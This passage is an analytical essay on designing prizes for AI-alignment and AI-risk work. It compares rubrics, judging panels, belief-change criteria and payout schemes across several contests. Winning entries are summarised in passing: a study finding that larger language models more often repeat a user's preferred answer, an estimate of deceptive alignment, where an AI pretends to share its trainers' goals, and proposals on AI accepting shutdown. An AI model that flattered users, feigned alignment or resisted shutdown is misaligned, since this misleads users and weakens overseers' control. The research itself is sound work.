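The method wins under the old rules' weights and the diagnosis falls below the cutoff of 85, but equal weights reverse both results without any change in the judges' scores. If understanding and limitations split the remaining weight equally, the order flips once the proposal's weight drops below about 45%.

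Nothing about alignment makes 50% the correct weight. An organiser who wants to find talented people has reason to give understanding more weight, while one who wants methods to try next year has reason to give the proposal more. Researchers who disagree about whether a good diagnosis is worth more than a rough method will disagree about the weights for the same reasons. The rubric is still useful because the organiser has to choose the weights once, in public, before anyone knows whose entry will benefit, but the scores still depend on a contested judgement.

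The wording of a criterion can matter as much. Under the old rules, an entry could earn the middle 50% by advancing the science of alignment in some way other than a proposal. A judge who takes that clause seriously might give the diagnosis 84 on this criterion instead of 72, which would raise its total to 90 and put it ahead of the method without any change in the weights. Judges would have faced this choice directly when scoring Maximilian Snyder's impossibility result, because it contains no proposal for building an agent.

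Read literally, the three criteria cover whether the entrant understands the problem, can explain how the proposal addresses it and can explain the proposal's limits, but not whether the proposal would work. A judge could follow the rules and give high marks to a clear account of a method she expects to fail, while a colleague, also following the rules, might mark it lower because he assumes that a method that fails cannot address the problem.

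Organisers can test a rubric before they publish it by inventing five or six entries, including the kinds they would not want to reject, and scoring them. If a short impossibility proof scores too low to advance but the organisers all think it should have won, they still have time to change the weights or the wording.

### Criteria without weights

Cotton-Barratt, in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, set no weights at all. He gave the AI Impacts judges four questions:

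- Does the entry tackle an important part of the subject?
- Does it contain good analysis or valuable new ideas?
- Is the writing clear, succinct and "epistemically appropriate", which presumably means no more confident than the arguments allow?
- Does it offer something the judges would be excited to see others build on?

The word "or" in the second question let judges support entries with different strengths. Linh Chi Nguyen, one of the judges, trusted Rudolf Laine's essay on wisdom because it answered or at least acknowledged nearly every objection that occurred to her, but she found no big original idea in it. Her opinion of Thane Ruthenis's essay was almost the opposite: she found it full of interesting ideas, but it mostly stated them without arguing for them. She supported a top prize for both. Laine received $7,000 and Ruthenis $6,000. A rubric with separate marks for analysis and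 ideas would have forced the panel to decide which it valued more, and that decision might have determined which essay ranked higher.

Unweighted criteria also let a judge vote for an entry despite a serious doubt. Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel won $500 for an essay on a type of reasoning that they thought language models would need for philosophy. Nguyen enjoyed it, but her best guess was that improving this ability would do more harm than good, because it would also advance dangerous capabilities. A judge with that worry could answer the fourth question by saying they were not excited to see such work continue, but the rules did not make the worry a reason to refuse a prize.

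After the judging, Andreas Stuhlmüller, another member of the panel, said he would like work in this field to clarify the concepts, be soundly reasoned, and connect to experiments or working systems. He estimated that the essays had between one and one and a half of these features on average, and noted that they didn't all have the same ones. Ranking a well-reasoned essay against a concrete one would again require weighting the features. Stuhlmüller suggested a use for his list that doesn't require weights, which is to score an essay on each feature and then develop it where it is weakest. A rubric may therefore help entrants decide what to work on even if judges find it unhelpful for picking a winner.

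The Future of Life Foundation went further in the same direction for its 2026 competition on AI tools for investigating disputed questions. In *Judging Criteria*, it lists seven dimensions:

- epistemic uplift: the entry helps a thoughtful person reason better about the case
- generalizability: the method works on questions of different kinds
- compounding and shareability: other people can build on what it produces
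- scalability: it improves with more computing power, better models or more contributors
- methodological transparency: others can evaluate, repeat and criticise it
- adversarial robustness: it holds up when readers or sources try to twist the outcome
- insight contribution: it changes how the judges think about the problem

An entry could win one of the largest prizes with a deep contribution on only a few of the seven, though the Foundation expected strong entries to engage with most of them. This flexibility suits a contest whose entries may range from a data format to a critique of someone else's method, but it makes it hard for entrants to predict how the judges will compare a deep entry with a broad one.

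Even without weights, the rubric can favour some qualities over others. Three of its seven dimensions, generalizability, compounding and scalability, concern how far a method will spread or grow. If a judge scored each dimension out of ten and added the results, spread and growth would count three times as much as helping someone reason well about the case at hand. Candour about uncertainty would earn credit under epistemic uplift, transparency and robustness. The Foundation never asked judges to add up scores, but a judge who keeps a mental tally may be doing so. Sourbut and Jacobson, who announced the competition, wrote that they cared most about whether an entry helps people reason, generalises, scales and compounds. This rough weighting would have been more useful to judges in the rubric itself.

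The most original part of the Foundation's guidance is that judges should compare each entry with what existing AI tools produce on the same question. Before scoring, a judge should try either a "deep research" product, which searches the web and writes a report, or a careful investigation with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming. To score well, an entry should be meaningfully better than the result. Judges should also run a submitted tool on a question they are curious about, and prefer a rough prototype with a clear method to a polished one with an obscure method.

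Judges can make this comparison even when nobody knows the right answer to the question under investigation. Sourbut and Jacobson point out that six Bayesian analyses of the same evidence on the origin of COVID-19 differed by 23 orders of magnitude. A judge who cannot say which analysis is right can still see that one tool traces a claim to its source and another does not.

Organisers of conceptual alignment contests could borrow the idea by putting their own question to a strong AI model and giving judges the answers as a baseline. An essay that adds nothing to those answers hardly deserves a prize for new thinking. But the baseline rises whenever a company releases a better model, so organisers should name the model and the date. Otherwise, an entry that beats the baseline at the deadline may fall short a month later. The comparison also doesn't help judges choose between entries that beat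 the baseline in different ways.

The Foundation has since published its results, and one award shows how judges used these criteria. In *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest*, Lewis (2026) describes his prize for work on HowTruthful, a website that shows one statement at a time with the arguments for and against it. People rate each statement's truthfulness on a five-point scale. For the contest, he wrote instructions that let an AI agent turn documents and videos into this format but leave the ratings to people. His $5,000 prize is the lowest amount in the range for entries the Foundation considered promising.

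The judges' published comment was more about the website's interface than the AI instructions. They disagreed about the interface, which some found charmingly minimal, and hinted that such disagreement was common in the contest. None of the rubric's seven dimensions mentions interfaces, so a judge could have counted a pleasant one as epistemic uplift or ignored it as the sort of polish that the guidance told judges to discount. The panel's main suggestion was to do more server-side work so that many people could use the tool together. This fits the rubric better, because it is close to what the Foundation meant by compounding.

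### What the judges rewarded

The signed comments from AI Alignment Awards show the panel's values more clearly than the weights do. In the seven comments, no judge predicts that a proposal will work. Wentworth had doubts about Ruthenis's proposal but praised his grasp of the problem. Paul de Font-Reaulx won $5,000 for an essay arguing that people value some things because they lead to others, and that an AI could use this structure to predict preferences nobody had told it about. Wentworth was nearly as blunt about this essay, calling the idea interesting and new to him but adding that the paper did little to develop it technically.

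Ngo wrote about the potential of two entries that each won $6,000. Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa proposed explaining an AI's behaviour through a series of ever simpler models. Ngo described the scheme as rough, with ideas that could be promising after further investigation. Elliot Nelson suggested that an agent would accept shutdown if it expected people to correct its beliefs and then put it back to work. Ngo thought this would probably depend on methods for finding out what a powerful model believes, which researchers would still have to develop, but he valued the paper as a step towards describing the agent's incentives formally.

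The largest prize went to Elliott Thornley's entry, which offered both understanding and a proposal. Soares praised Thornley for splitting the shutdown problem into separate assumptions and arguing about which of them a designer could weaken. Soares wanted a shorter paper and a deeper look at the consequences of giving up standard rules of rational choice, but called it "a great start". Thornley thought his training method was promising and listed several ways it might fail. The summaries of at least five of the seven winning entries discuss the entries' weaknesses. That would have earned marks under the old rubric's third criterion, although the contest's announcement also asked anyone who proposed a solution to discuss its limitations.

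These choices make sense because the organisers hoped to find promising researchers, draw attention to the two problems and make progress on them. Their main audience was newcomers, whom they didn't expect to solve either problem. When the goal is to find researchers, an entrant who understands why a plan fails may be more promising than one with a slightly better plan.

The AI Impacts panel also rewarded practical value. Gabriel Recchia won $3,000 for proposing that people build datasets to train and test AI on skills such as spotting errors and misleading statements. Nguyen found the proposal promising but neither very original nor detailed enough to guide a project, though she said she would much rather have an unoriginal idea that has an effect than an original one that nobody will ever use. Bradford Saad, a philosopher on the panel, wanted to encourage more sensible, straightforward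 work like this.

An organiser who cares about both understanding and usefulness could offer a prize for each. Judges would then not have to decide how many points for insight make up for a method that probably won't work. Entrants would also know which of the two they were being judged on, which they could not have learned from the old AI Alignment Awards rules.

### Who sits on the panel

The weights and wording leave a lot to the judges, so it matters who they are. Jan, a machine-learning researcher who criticised AI Alignment Awards along with Sam Bowman, objected to the four judges then listed: Soares, Wentworth, Ngo and Langosco. From a quick look at their publication records, Jan counted only one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference, on goal misgeneralization, by Langosco, who was still a doctoral student. Jan expected the panel to judge well, but thought outsiders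 would see a field that had hundreds of thousands of dollars and could not find one senior machine-learning researcher to take its ideas seriously.

The organisers replied that they had chosen judges for their ability to evaluate these particular problems, on which few researchers had worked. Langosco was first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralization, and Soares was first author of a founding paper on corrigibility. Ngo worked at OpenAI, and Soares ran a research organisation and had more than 500 citations. The organisers considered the judges reasonably, though not extremely, well credentialed, and thought this was fine. They added that several people in machine learning had seen the plans before the launch without calling them extremely weird, and that the contest was not mainly for established researchers.

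Jan was not convinced, and guessed that more than 60% of the people in Jan's lab would react badly if they looked up the judges. That is one person's estimate, but the organisers' reply mostly defended the judges' competence, which Jan had already granted. Their better point was about the audience, since Jan had said at the start that the objection might not matter if the contest wasn't for machine-learning researchers. Yet the organisers also wanted to raise awareness of alignment, and a panel that puts off the largest group of relevant experts makes this harder. Jan pointed out that the problem was easy to fix and offered to suggest names. The organisers invited suggestions, but all three judges in the final round came from the original four.

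The Inverse Scaling Prize, which Bowman used as a comparison, rewarded people for finding tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. He thought it raised some of the same suspicions, but that its rubric, larger panel and extra outside reviewers reduced them. Researchers can measure inverse scaling by giving the same task to models of several sizes, but they still have to judge whether a task on which large models fail is important or merely odd.

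One winning entry in the AI Alignment Awards relied on such measurements. Ethan Perez and three colleagues had language models write test questions about the behaviour of other models, producing 154 datasets. Human workers agreed with 90–100% of the labels. The team found, among other things, that larger models more often repeat a user's preferred answer, an example of inverse scaling. Ngo found the data useful but the evaluations limited, and the entry won $6,000, the same as Nelson's untested proposal about beliefs and shutdown. The measurements gave good evidence that the effect exists, but the judges still had to decide how much that was worth compared with a theoretical proposal.

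A mixed panel can also improve the judging itself. Saad had already met many of the interesting ideas in Ruthenis's AI Impacts essay in writing from the rationalist community, a loose group of people who discuss reasoning and AI, largely online. Nguyen was also sure that others had already discussed many of the essay's ideas. Saad suspected that academic philosophers who had never read the rationalist writing would greatly overestimate the essay's originality. A judge who knows only that writing can just as easily overestimate the originality of an idea that philosophers discussed earlier. If the rubric rewards novelty, the panel needs judges who between them know the places where an idea might already have appeared.

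Specialists in a small field often know the entrants, which creates conflicts of interest that clear criteria can't remove. Perez was an adviser to AI Alignment Awards, so the organisers paid his team's prize only to the other three members. Saad did not judge one AI Impacts entry because he had worked with its author on related research. Cotton-Barratt had promised blind judging for the main prizes "insofar as this is feasible", and many entrants were submitting links to work they had already published. Organisers should therefore ask judges to report any entry whose author they recognise, and recruit a spare judge. AI Impacts announced five judges and finished with four, after Wei Dai withdrew because of timing.

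## Rewarding entries that change the judges' minds

Under a belief-change criterion, judges reward an entry for how much it changes their minds. A funder might want this because the prize buys information it can use in its own decisions. In 2022, the Future Fund was deciding how to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, with AI among its top priorities. Beckstead wrote that its interest in AI depended on difficult judgement calls that outsiders had not examined closely enough. The fund thought it really possible that its concern about AI was a "misguided sideshow", that it should focus on AI even more, or that it was working on the wrong part of the problem. A $1.5 million prize would be well worth paying for an essay that showed $100 million in grants was going to the wrong place.

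The criterion also lets a funder pay for an argument about the distant future without waiting to see whether it proves correct, because the judges only have to know what they believed before and after reading it.

### The Future Fund's thresholds

Beckstead published his own probabilities for three claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he roughly defined as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. He said he would be equally willing to bet on either side at those odds. The fund tied its largest prizes to how far an entry moved his probabilities.

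| Claim | Starting probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The fund insisted on large changes because they would have clearer consequences for its work and be easier to recognise. It also offered $200,000 for an analysis that became the standard reference on one of the claims, and $200,000 for the "canonical critique" of its position, even if neither moved a probability past a threshold. It offered smaller prizes of $50,000 and $15,000 for other entries that informed the fund.

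Some arguments that should have changed the fund's spending could not win a prize. In a comment on the announcement by Beckstead and colleagues, Michael Dickens pointed out that there was no prize for showing that the fund was focusing on the wrong aspect of AI. In another comment's example, raising the estimated cost of solving alignment tenfold would reduce the value of each dollar spent as much as lowering the probability of catastrophe from 15% to 1.5%, and might be much easier to argue for. Beckstead replied that the contest was an experiment and that the fund had started with something it could judge relatively cleanly.

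Entrants also needed to know why Beckstead held his beliefs. One reader, Habryka, began writing a case for higher risk but felt stuck because he didn't know where Beckstead was most uncertain. Beckstead referred him to a report by Joe Carlsmith that divides the risk into premises and gives each a probability. An entrant could then argue that one of the premises should have a higher or lower probability. If an organiser publishes only the final probability, entrants have to guess which part of the reasoning to dispute.

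The contest was due to close on 23 December 2022, but FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff resigned before anyone won a prize. Some entrants had already worked on their entries. One, who writes as porby, said the time spent on the entry was on top of work funded by a part-time AI safety grant, and that the essay would almost certainly not exist without a financial incentive.

### Open Philanthropy's version

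Open Philanthropy announced a replacement in November 2022 so that this effort would not be wasted. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) gave the full rules and promised $225,000 for six essays. Entrants could address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070.

The judging had three rounds:

1. A screening panel graded every essay blind, only to remove any that were not good-faith entries.
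2. A panel of judges chose at least 24 finalists.
3. The judges chose two winners each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000.

In the last two rounds, judges based 67% of their decision on how far an essay uncovered considerations that changed their beliefs, and 33% on how far it clarified the underlying concepts. An essay could change a judge's beliefs by moving their central estimate, changing the shape of their probability distribution, or identifying a question on which further research would be valuable, even if no estimate changed. These options made the contest more flexible than the Future Fund's.

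Open Philanthropy's anonymous judges started from very different beliefs. Their probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, and their probabilities of catastrophe from about 5% to about 50%. The average of their probabilities would therefore be a poor measure of what they learned. If an essay moved one judge from 10% to 20% and another from 45% to 35%, their average would stay at 27.5% even though both had changed their minds considerably.

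Schukraft announced six winners from 135 entries:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow ($50,000) argued from interest rates that markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Either the markets are wrong or such AI is not coming soon.
- Quintin Pope ($50,000) argued that human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly become much more capable. Humans made their leap for reasons specific to evolution, he thought, and people could manage the sudden gains that AI might make in other ways.
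- David Wheaton ($37,500) put the default chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its trainers' goals, below 1%.
- Zach Freitas-Groff ($37,500) estimated the risk of an AI takeover by starting from classes of comparable cases.
- Michael Cohen ($25,000) argued that training AI to imitate people probably poses no existential risk.
- Alex Bates ($25,000) combined survey forecasts of the steps leading to catastrophe, taking account of uncertainty about each.

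Schukraft was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, because the contest sought the best challenges to the funder's views. But he did not think the essays had moved the judges' views "a ton". Belief change had most of the weight in the judging, but Open Philanthropy had promised six prizes, so six essays would win even if every change was small. The Future Fund's thresholds would then have left its largest prizes unclaimed. An organiser who wants to pay only for large changes needs to set a minimum change for winning a prize, as well as giving belief change a heavy weight.

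### A judge who moves from 20% to 10%

Suppose a judge gives AGI by 2043 a 20% chance, then reads an essay and lowers this to 10%. The odds have fallen from 1:4 to 1:9, a factor of 2.25. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, the judge must think the essay's evidence is 2.25 times as likely if AGI does not arrive by 2043 as if it does. If the judge were Beckstead, the essay would have earned $500,000.

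Suppose two more judges start from opposite ends of Open Philanthropy's range, read the same essay, and agree exactly on the strength of its evidence.

| Starting probability | Starting odds | Odds divided by 2.25 | New probability | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.049 | 4.7% | 5.3 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.111 | 10% | 10 |
| 45% | 0.818 | 0.364 | 26.7% | 18.3 |

The last judge's opinion shifts more than three times as far as the first judge's, so the last judge scores the essay much higher, even though the two agree about the argument.

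Nuño Sempere, commenting on the rules published by Beckstead and colleagues, suggested paying a fixed sum per bit of change. If one bit means doubling or halving the odds, all three judges have moved by 1.17 bits and the distortion disappears. By this measure, the Future Fund's thresholds were uneven. To win $1.5 million on the catastrophe question, an entrant arguing for lower risk had to divide the odds by 5.7, while one arguing for higher risk had to multiply them by 17.

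Owen Cotton-Barratt used an example to explain a drawback of paying by the bit. A funder thinks short and long timelines to AGI are equally likely and splits its money equally between projects suited to each. If it becomes 51% confident in short timelines, it moves 1% of its money, and that money does only about 1% more good than before. If it becomes 60% confident, it moves 10%, which does about 10% more good. A change ten times as large is therefore worth about a hundred times as much. Sempere accepted that large changes might be far more valuable, but he thought rewarding information was less open to distortion than rewarding changed minds.

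The order of reading matters too. If two independent essays each divide the odds by 1.5, the first moves the judge from 20% to 14.3% and the second from 14.3% to 10%, so only the second reaches the threshold. Sempere objected that the prize would go to the later essay or to neither. The Future Fund's rules did let the fund split a prize between entries that triggered it together, but only at the fund's discretion.

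Splitting the prize is harder when two essays make the same point. A judge who changes their mind after reading the first learns little from the second, even if the second argues the point better. Organisers can give each judge the essays in a different random order and record the judge's estimate after each one. This would spread the advantage of being read first, but would not help with arguments that all the judges knew before the contest.

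Reactions to the market essay showed how much this prior knowledge matters. Commenting on Schukraft's announcement of the results, Daniel Eth wrote that it was already obvious that markets did not expect AGI soon, and that he could not see what the judges had learned. Matthew Barnett found the essay valuable because it tested an obvious theory against precise predictions, though informal evidence had changed his views more. A judge who had never thought about markets might have changed their views more than either of them did.

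Entrants may respond by keeping good ideas to themselves. In a comment on *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022), porby reported noticing an incentive in another prize to conceal information so that the entry would seem more novel, but published the information anyway.

### Persuasive essays and correct ones

A bad argument can also change a judge's mind greatly. Sempere worried that someone with evidence on both sides would present only the side that moved the judge towards a threshold. A fluent writer who leaves out a serious objection can do better than a careful one who includes it, unless the judges think of the objection themselves. Beckstead tried to discourage this by telling entrants that the fund liked fair accounts of opposing views, though he did not require them.

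He also said the fund liked explicit probabilities and arguments in the style of analytic philosophy, with clear premises leading to a conclusion. These preferences make arguments easier to check but also help people who already write that way. Schukraft acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's judges might similarly miss an excellent point from someone with a very different worldview, because the judges were less familiar with the conventions of that person's writing.

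Readers disputed whether some of the winning essays should have changed anyone's mind. Bates averaged the forecasts using a geometric mean of the odds, which gives high estimates less influence than an ordinary average. Zach Stein-Perlman thought the headline figure should have been the ordinary average of the probabilities, 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean but thought the essay made a worse mistake by treating forecasts of the successive steps as independent. A judge who missed these objections might have lowered their estimate too far, and under the criterion that error would have counted in the essay's favour.

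Rebuttals are at a disadvantage. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had helped run the AI Alignment Prize, had already published a reply to the market essay but had not thought to enter it. Suppose he had entered it, and the essay lowered a judge's estimate from 20% to 10% before the reply raised it back to 20%. The reply would earn as much as the essay. But if the judge read the reply first, it would earn almost nothing, because there would be no mistaken belief to correct.

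An essay that rightly confirms what the judges believe has the same problem. A judge might expect that a few good arguments could move the 20% estimate to 5% or 40%. After reading a thorough essay, the judge may still say 20% but be much less likely to change that number later. The funder could then make longer commitments or spend less on checking its assumptions, so the essay has been useful even though the estimate hasn't changed.

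Charlie Dougherty suggested a prize for arguments that confirm the fund's views with better reasoning, and compared the contest's bias to journals' preference for surprising results. Beckstead had already addressed this kind of concern, writing that the bias was hard to avoid because the fund wanted information that would change its decisions. People who agreed with him could still win $200,000 for a standard reference, much less than the largest prize for changing his mind. Under Open Philanthropy's rules, an essay that changed no beliefs could earn credit only for clarifying concepts, which had a third of the weight.

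### The argument over outside judges

If the judges' beliefs determine who wins, the choice of judges matters even more than it does with a rubric. In 2022, the philosopher David Thorstad asked the Future Fund to include judges who were less worried about AI risk. In 2023, commenting on the rules published by Schukraft and Favaloro, he asked Open Philanthropy for a broader panel. He argued that its staff held strong and unusual views about AI, and cited social scientists' concern that like-minded groups drift towards groupthink and extremism, especially when members choose to join and talk mostly online. He expected the contest mainly to confirm what the group already believed.

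Thorstad described what he considered normal practice for a scientific prize. The funder would have at most one or two of its own people on the panel. The others would mostly be leading scientists, academics and industry professionals, perhaps with a few policymakers. Entrants would have at least six months to do original research, and if the prize was for a single piece of work, the judges would not know who wrote it.

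A commenter called Larks replied that the contest existed to inform Open Philanthropy, which was therefore the best judge of whether an entry had done so. If the panel included a social conservative, for example, someone might win by appealing to her with arguments that Open Philanthropy found unconvincing. Larks thought concern about narrow thinking was a reason to hire and attract a wider range of people, but not to change the judges. Schukraft said the organisers had considered outside judges but decided against them because outsiders would find it harder to represent the funder's point of view.

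Thorstad answered that the arguments Open Philanthropy finds informative may differ from those that actually are. Another commenter, David Mathers, went further, arguing that a funder could commit to acting on the judgement of a diverse group it trusted, and would then have no special reason to ask what its own staff found convincing.

Larks is right that only Open Philanthropy can report whether an essay changed its beliefs. But it also wants its new beliefs to be more accurate than the old ones, and its staff have no special authority on whether they are. Outside experts could check a persuasive essay for errors the staff might share, or identify a strong argument the staff had dismissed.

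Outside experts could share the judging of Open Philanthropy's two criteria with its staff. The experts could score how well an essay clarifies the concepts, since this doesn't require them to represent the funder's views. They could also review the finalists' arguments before the staff record any change in their beliefs. The staff would still decide what had informed them, but only after hearing the experts' objections. The Future Fund instead planned a second panel of forecasters that could recommend additional prizes.

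### Four months of paid persuasion

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an experiment that tested how far arguments about existential risk change informed people's views. The 169 participants included experts on AI and other threats, as well as superforecasters, who have a record of accurately predicting events up to about two years ahead.

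Hadshar describes four stages in which participants made forecasts, explained their reasons and revised both with a team. The organisers paid prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy. Nobody could check forecasts about 2050 or 2100, so for these questions the organisers rewarded participants who accurately predicted what the others would say. This gave people a reason to understand views they did not share.

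The AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed at the end. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

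Karger and colleagues thought this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but would make more sense if they were looking for support for their existing views and had little fear of being proved wrong soon. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

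The format may explain part of the result. Participants later said they had communicated mostly through written comments and that many explanations looked rushed. One remembered often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded from memory. Another thought strong team identities had made people stubborn. A contest judge who reads a polished essay and talks to its author might be easier to persuade.

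Even so, the tournament is a reason not to treat an unchanged mind as evidence of a weak argument. The participants had time, money at stake and access to people who disagreed with them. If their beliefs barely changed, a good essay could easily fail to persuade a judge who reads it once.

The tournament also showed that a funder can learn from people who fail to persuade each other. Open Philanthropy gave the Institute $75,000, more than any single prize in its own contest, for what Schukraft called the best recent challenge to its AI worldview.

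In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 1% for human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Beckstead had given the Future Fund's starting estimate as a 15% chance of catastrophe under the same condition, and offered $1.5 million to anyone who moved it below 3%. His definition of catastrophe was broader and had no end date, so part of the gap comes from wording. But if the Fund had simply adopted the superforecasters' view, it might have reached the threshold for its largest prize without reading a new argument.

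In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute held a more intensive follow-up discussion between 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it, to find out why they disagreed. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, while the concerned group's was 20%. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information or exposure to other views could not explain the gap, because the project had given participants plenty of both without changing their beliefs dramatically.

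By 2025, the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

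Across all the resolved questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with how much long-term risk people expected. The results therefore don't yet show which side should have changed its mind.

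## Dividing the money when no entry solves the problem

Nobody solved alignment, the shutdown problem or ELK in the three contests on those subjects, yet the organisers paid entrants about $400,000. Organisers who expect a similar result have to decide beforehand what partial progress is worth. They have six main options:

- A fixed schedule sets the amounts for first place, second place and so on before anyone enters.
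- A threshold pays every entry that meets a stated condition.
- Discretionary tiers give a range of amounts, and the judges decide where each entry falls.
- Honourable mentions pay a small sum to entries that fall short of a prize.
- Retroactive prizes reward work that people did without entering.
- A top prize that judges may withhold promises a large sum for an exceptional entry and costs nothing if none arrives.

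Most contests combine several of these. The ELK contest used all of them except the fixed schedule.

### What five contests paid

The table includes Cluelessness Critiques, a 2026 contest that invited replies to the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni. He argues that people who want to help everyone impartially have no justified way to tell which actions do more good overall.

| Contest | Entries | Awards | Share paid | Largest award | Total paid | Average payout per entry |
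|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK prize | 197 | 32 prizes, 24 mentions | 28% | $20,000 | $274,000 | $1,391 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 7 prizes, 5 or 6 mentions | 10–11% | $16,000 | $66,000 or $67,000 | $559 or $568 |
| AI Impacts essay competition | 90 | 4 top prizes, 10 runners-up | 16% | $7,000 | $25,000 | $278 |
| Open Philanthropy worldviews contest | 135 | 6 prizes | 4% | $50,000 | $225,000 | $1,667 |
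| Cluelessness Critiques | 76 | 3 essay prizes | 4% | $2,500 | $5,500 | $72 |

Two of the totals need explaining. AI Alignment Awards announced five honourable mentions of $1,000 but listed six recipients, one of them anonymous. The Cluelessness figure leaves out $1,500 that Aldred and Tremlett awarded for comments on the essays (*Results*, 2026).

The last column is what an entrant could expect to earn if every entry had the same chance. The ELK entrant who spent about six hours in all would have earned more than $200 an hour from an average payout. But the average doesn't show how widely the money was shared. Of the two most generous contests, Open Philanthropy's paid more per entry than the Alignment Research Center's ELK contest, but 96% of its entrants won nothing, compared with 72% for ELK.

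### Paying everyone above a bar

The Alignment Research Center promised $5,000 for any ELK proposal that required a new counterexample, so its judges never had to decide whether the twentieth-best proposal was better than the twenty-first. A threshold also makes conflicts of interest easier to handle. The Alignment Research Center would have paid Holden Karnofsky $15,000 in the first round, but he could not accept a prize because he sat on its board. This did not affect anyone else's award, whereas with ranked prizes the organisers would have had to decide whether everyone below him moved up a place.

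The disadvantage is that organisers don't know in advance what they will owe. At $5,000 each, 197 successful proposals would have cost $985,000, minus any savings from the Center not paying separately for several proposals from the same person. An organiser can cap the total by setting aside, say, $200,000 and promising each qualifying entry $5,000, or an equal share of the pool if more than 40 qualify.

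Judges also have to apply the same standard throughout the contest. The Center paid $70,000 for the first 30 proposals, an average of about $2,300 each, and $204,000 for the other 167, or about $1,200 each. It acknowledged that its standards were slightly inconsistent between the first and second halves of the contest, but the difference may instead be because the early proposals were better. Judges could check whether their standards have shifted by rereading a few early entries at the end.

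A threshold still leaves judges with close decisions, now about which entries meet it. An ELK proposal that met the threshold earned $5,000, while one that fell just short earned at most a $1,000 honourable mention.

### When the judges cannot see the ranks

For the AI Impacts competition, Cotton-Barratt announced a first prize of $10,000, a second prize of $5,000, four category prizes of $2,000 and four runner-up prizes of $500. The gap between first and second was $5,000, a lot of money to depend on an order the judges did not fully agree on.

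AI Impacts changed the prize schedule after the judging. It divided $20,000 among the top four entries as $7,000, $6,000, $4,000 and $3,000, and paid $500 each to ten runners-up instead of the planned four. It also dropped the category prizes, because many entries belonged to several categories and people would have disagreed about how to classify them.

The organisers kept the total at $25,000 and tried not to break any commitment that entrants might reasonably have relied on, in particular a prize of at least $2,000 for the best entry in a category. They kept that commitment because the top four included entries from every category. But Rudolf Laine, who came first, received $3,000 less than the advertised first prize, although the published rules allowed judges to split prizes only in a tie. The new amounts were fairer to the other three winners, but an organiser who expects to need the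 freedom to change prizes should reserve it in the rules. The AI Alignment Prize did so by announcing only a minimum pool and minimum prizes.

Open Philanthropy paid two winners at each of three levels, so its judges had to sort the six winners into pairs but didn't have to rank the two within each pair. Cluelessness Critiques planned prizes of $2,500, $1,500 and $1,000, according to *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition*. When the judges tied two essays for second place, the organisers paid each author $1,500. That cost $500 more than planned and let the judges avoid a distinction they evidently didn't want to make.

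### Top prizes that nobody won

Three of the contests advertised a maximum prize far above the largest they paid. The Alignment Research Center offered up to $50,000, and the largest prize it paid was $20,000. AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 and paid at most $16,000, though it had warned entrants that most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000. The Cluelessness judges withheld an "outlier prize" of up to $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds.

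Withholding a top prize protects the funder from paying for a breakthrough no one made. It also lets the judges decide what counts as exceptional after seeing the entries, which gives entrants reason to discount the advertised amount. The Cluelessness organisers narrowed that discretion by describing two ways to win. An entrant could offer a solution as promising as the existing ones, or an objection strong enough to give an impartial altruist real grounds to reject DiGiovanni's conclusion.

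The prize also stayed open after the contest. Macroscopic Ventures, the funder, may pay people to develop promising ideas, and the results could still win. This suits philosophical work, which can take longer than a summer. But Aldred and Tremlett warn that the panel may change, so someone who starts a long project now doesn't know who will judge it.

ALTER offered a single $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to one research agenda by October 2023, with a possible research job for the winner. An organiser who wants one new colleague may not mind that the second-best entrant gets nothing, but a single prize makes a long project a much riskier use of entrants' time.

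### Small awards and what readers take them to mean

Small awards let an organiser encourage people whose work is not yet good enough for a large award. Cotton-Barratt allowed the AI Impacts judges to award the $500 prizes with a preference for people early in their careers. The Alignment Research Center paid for ideas it had already considered, because a major purpose of its contest was to support people while they learned the problem.

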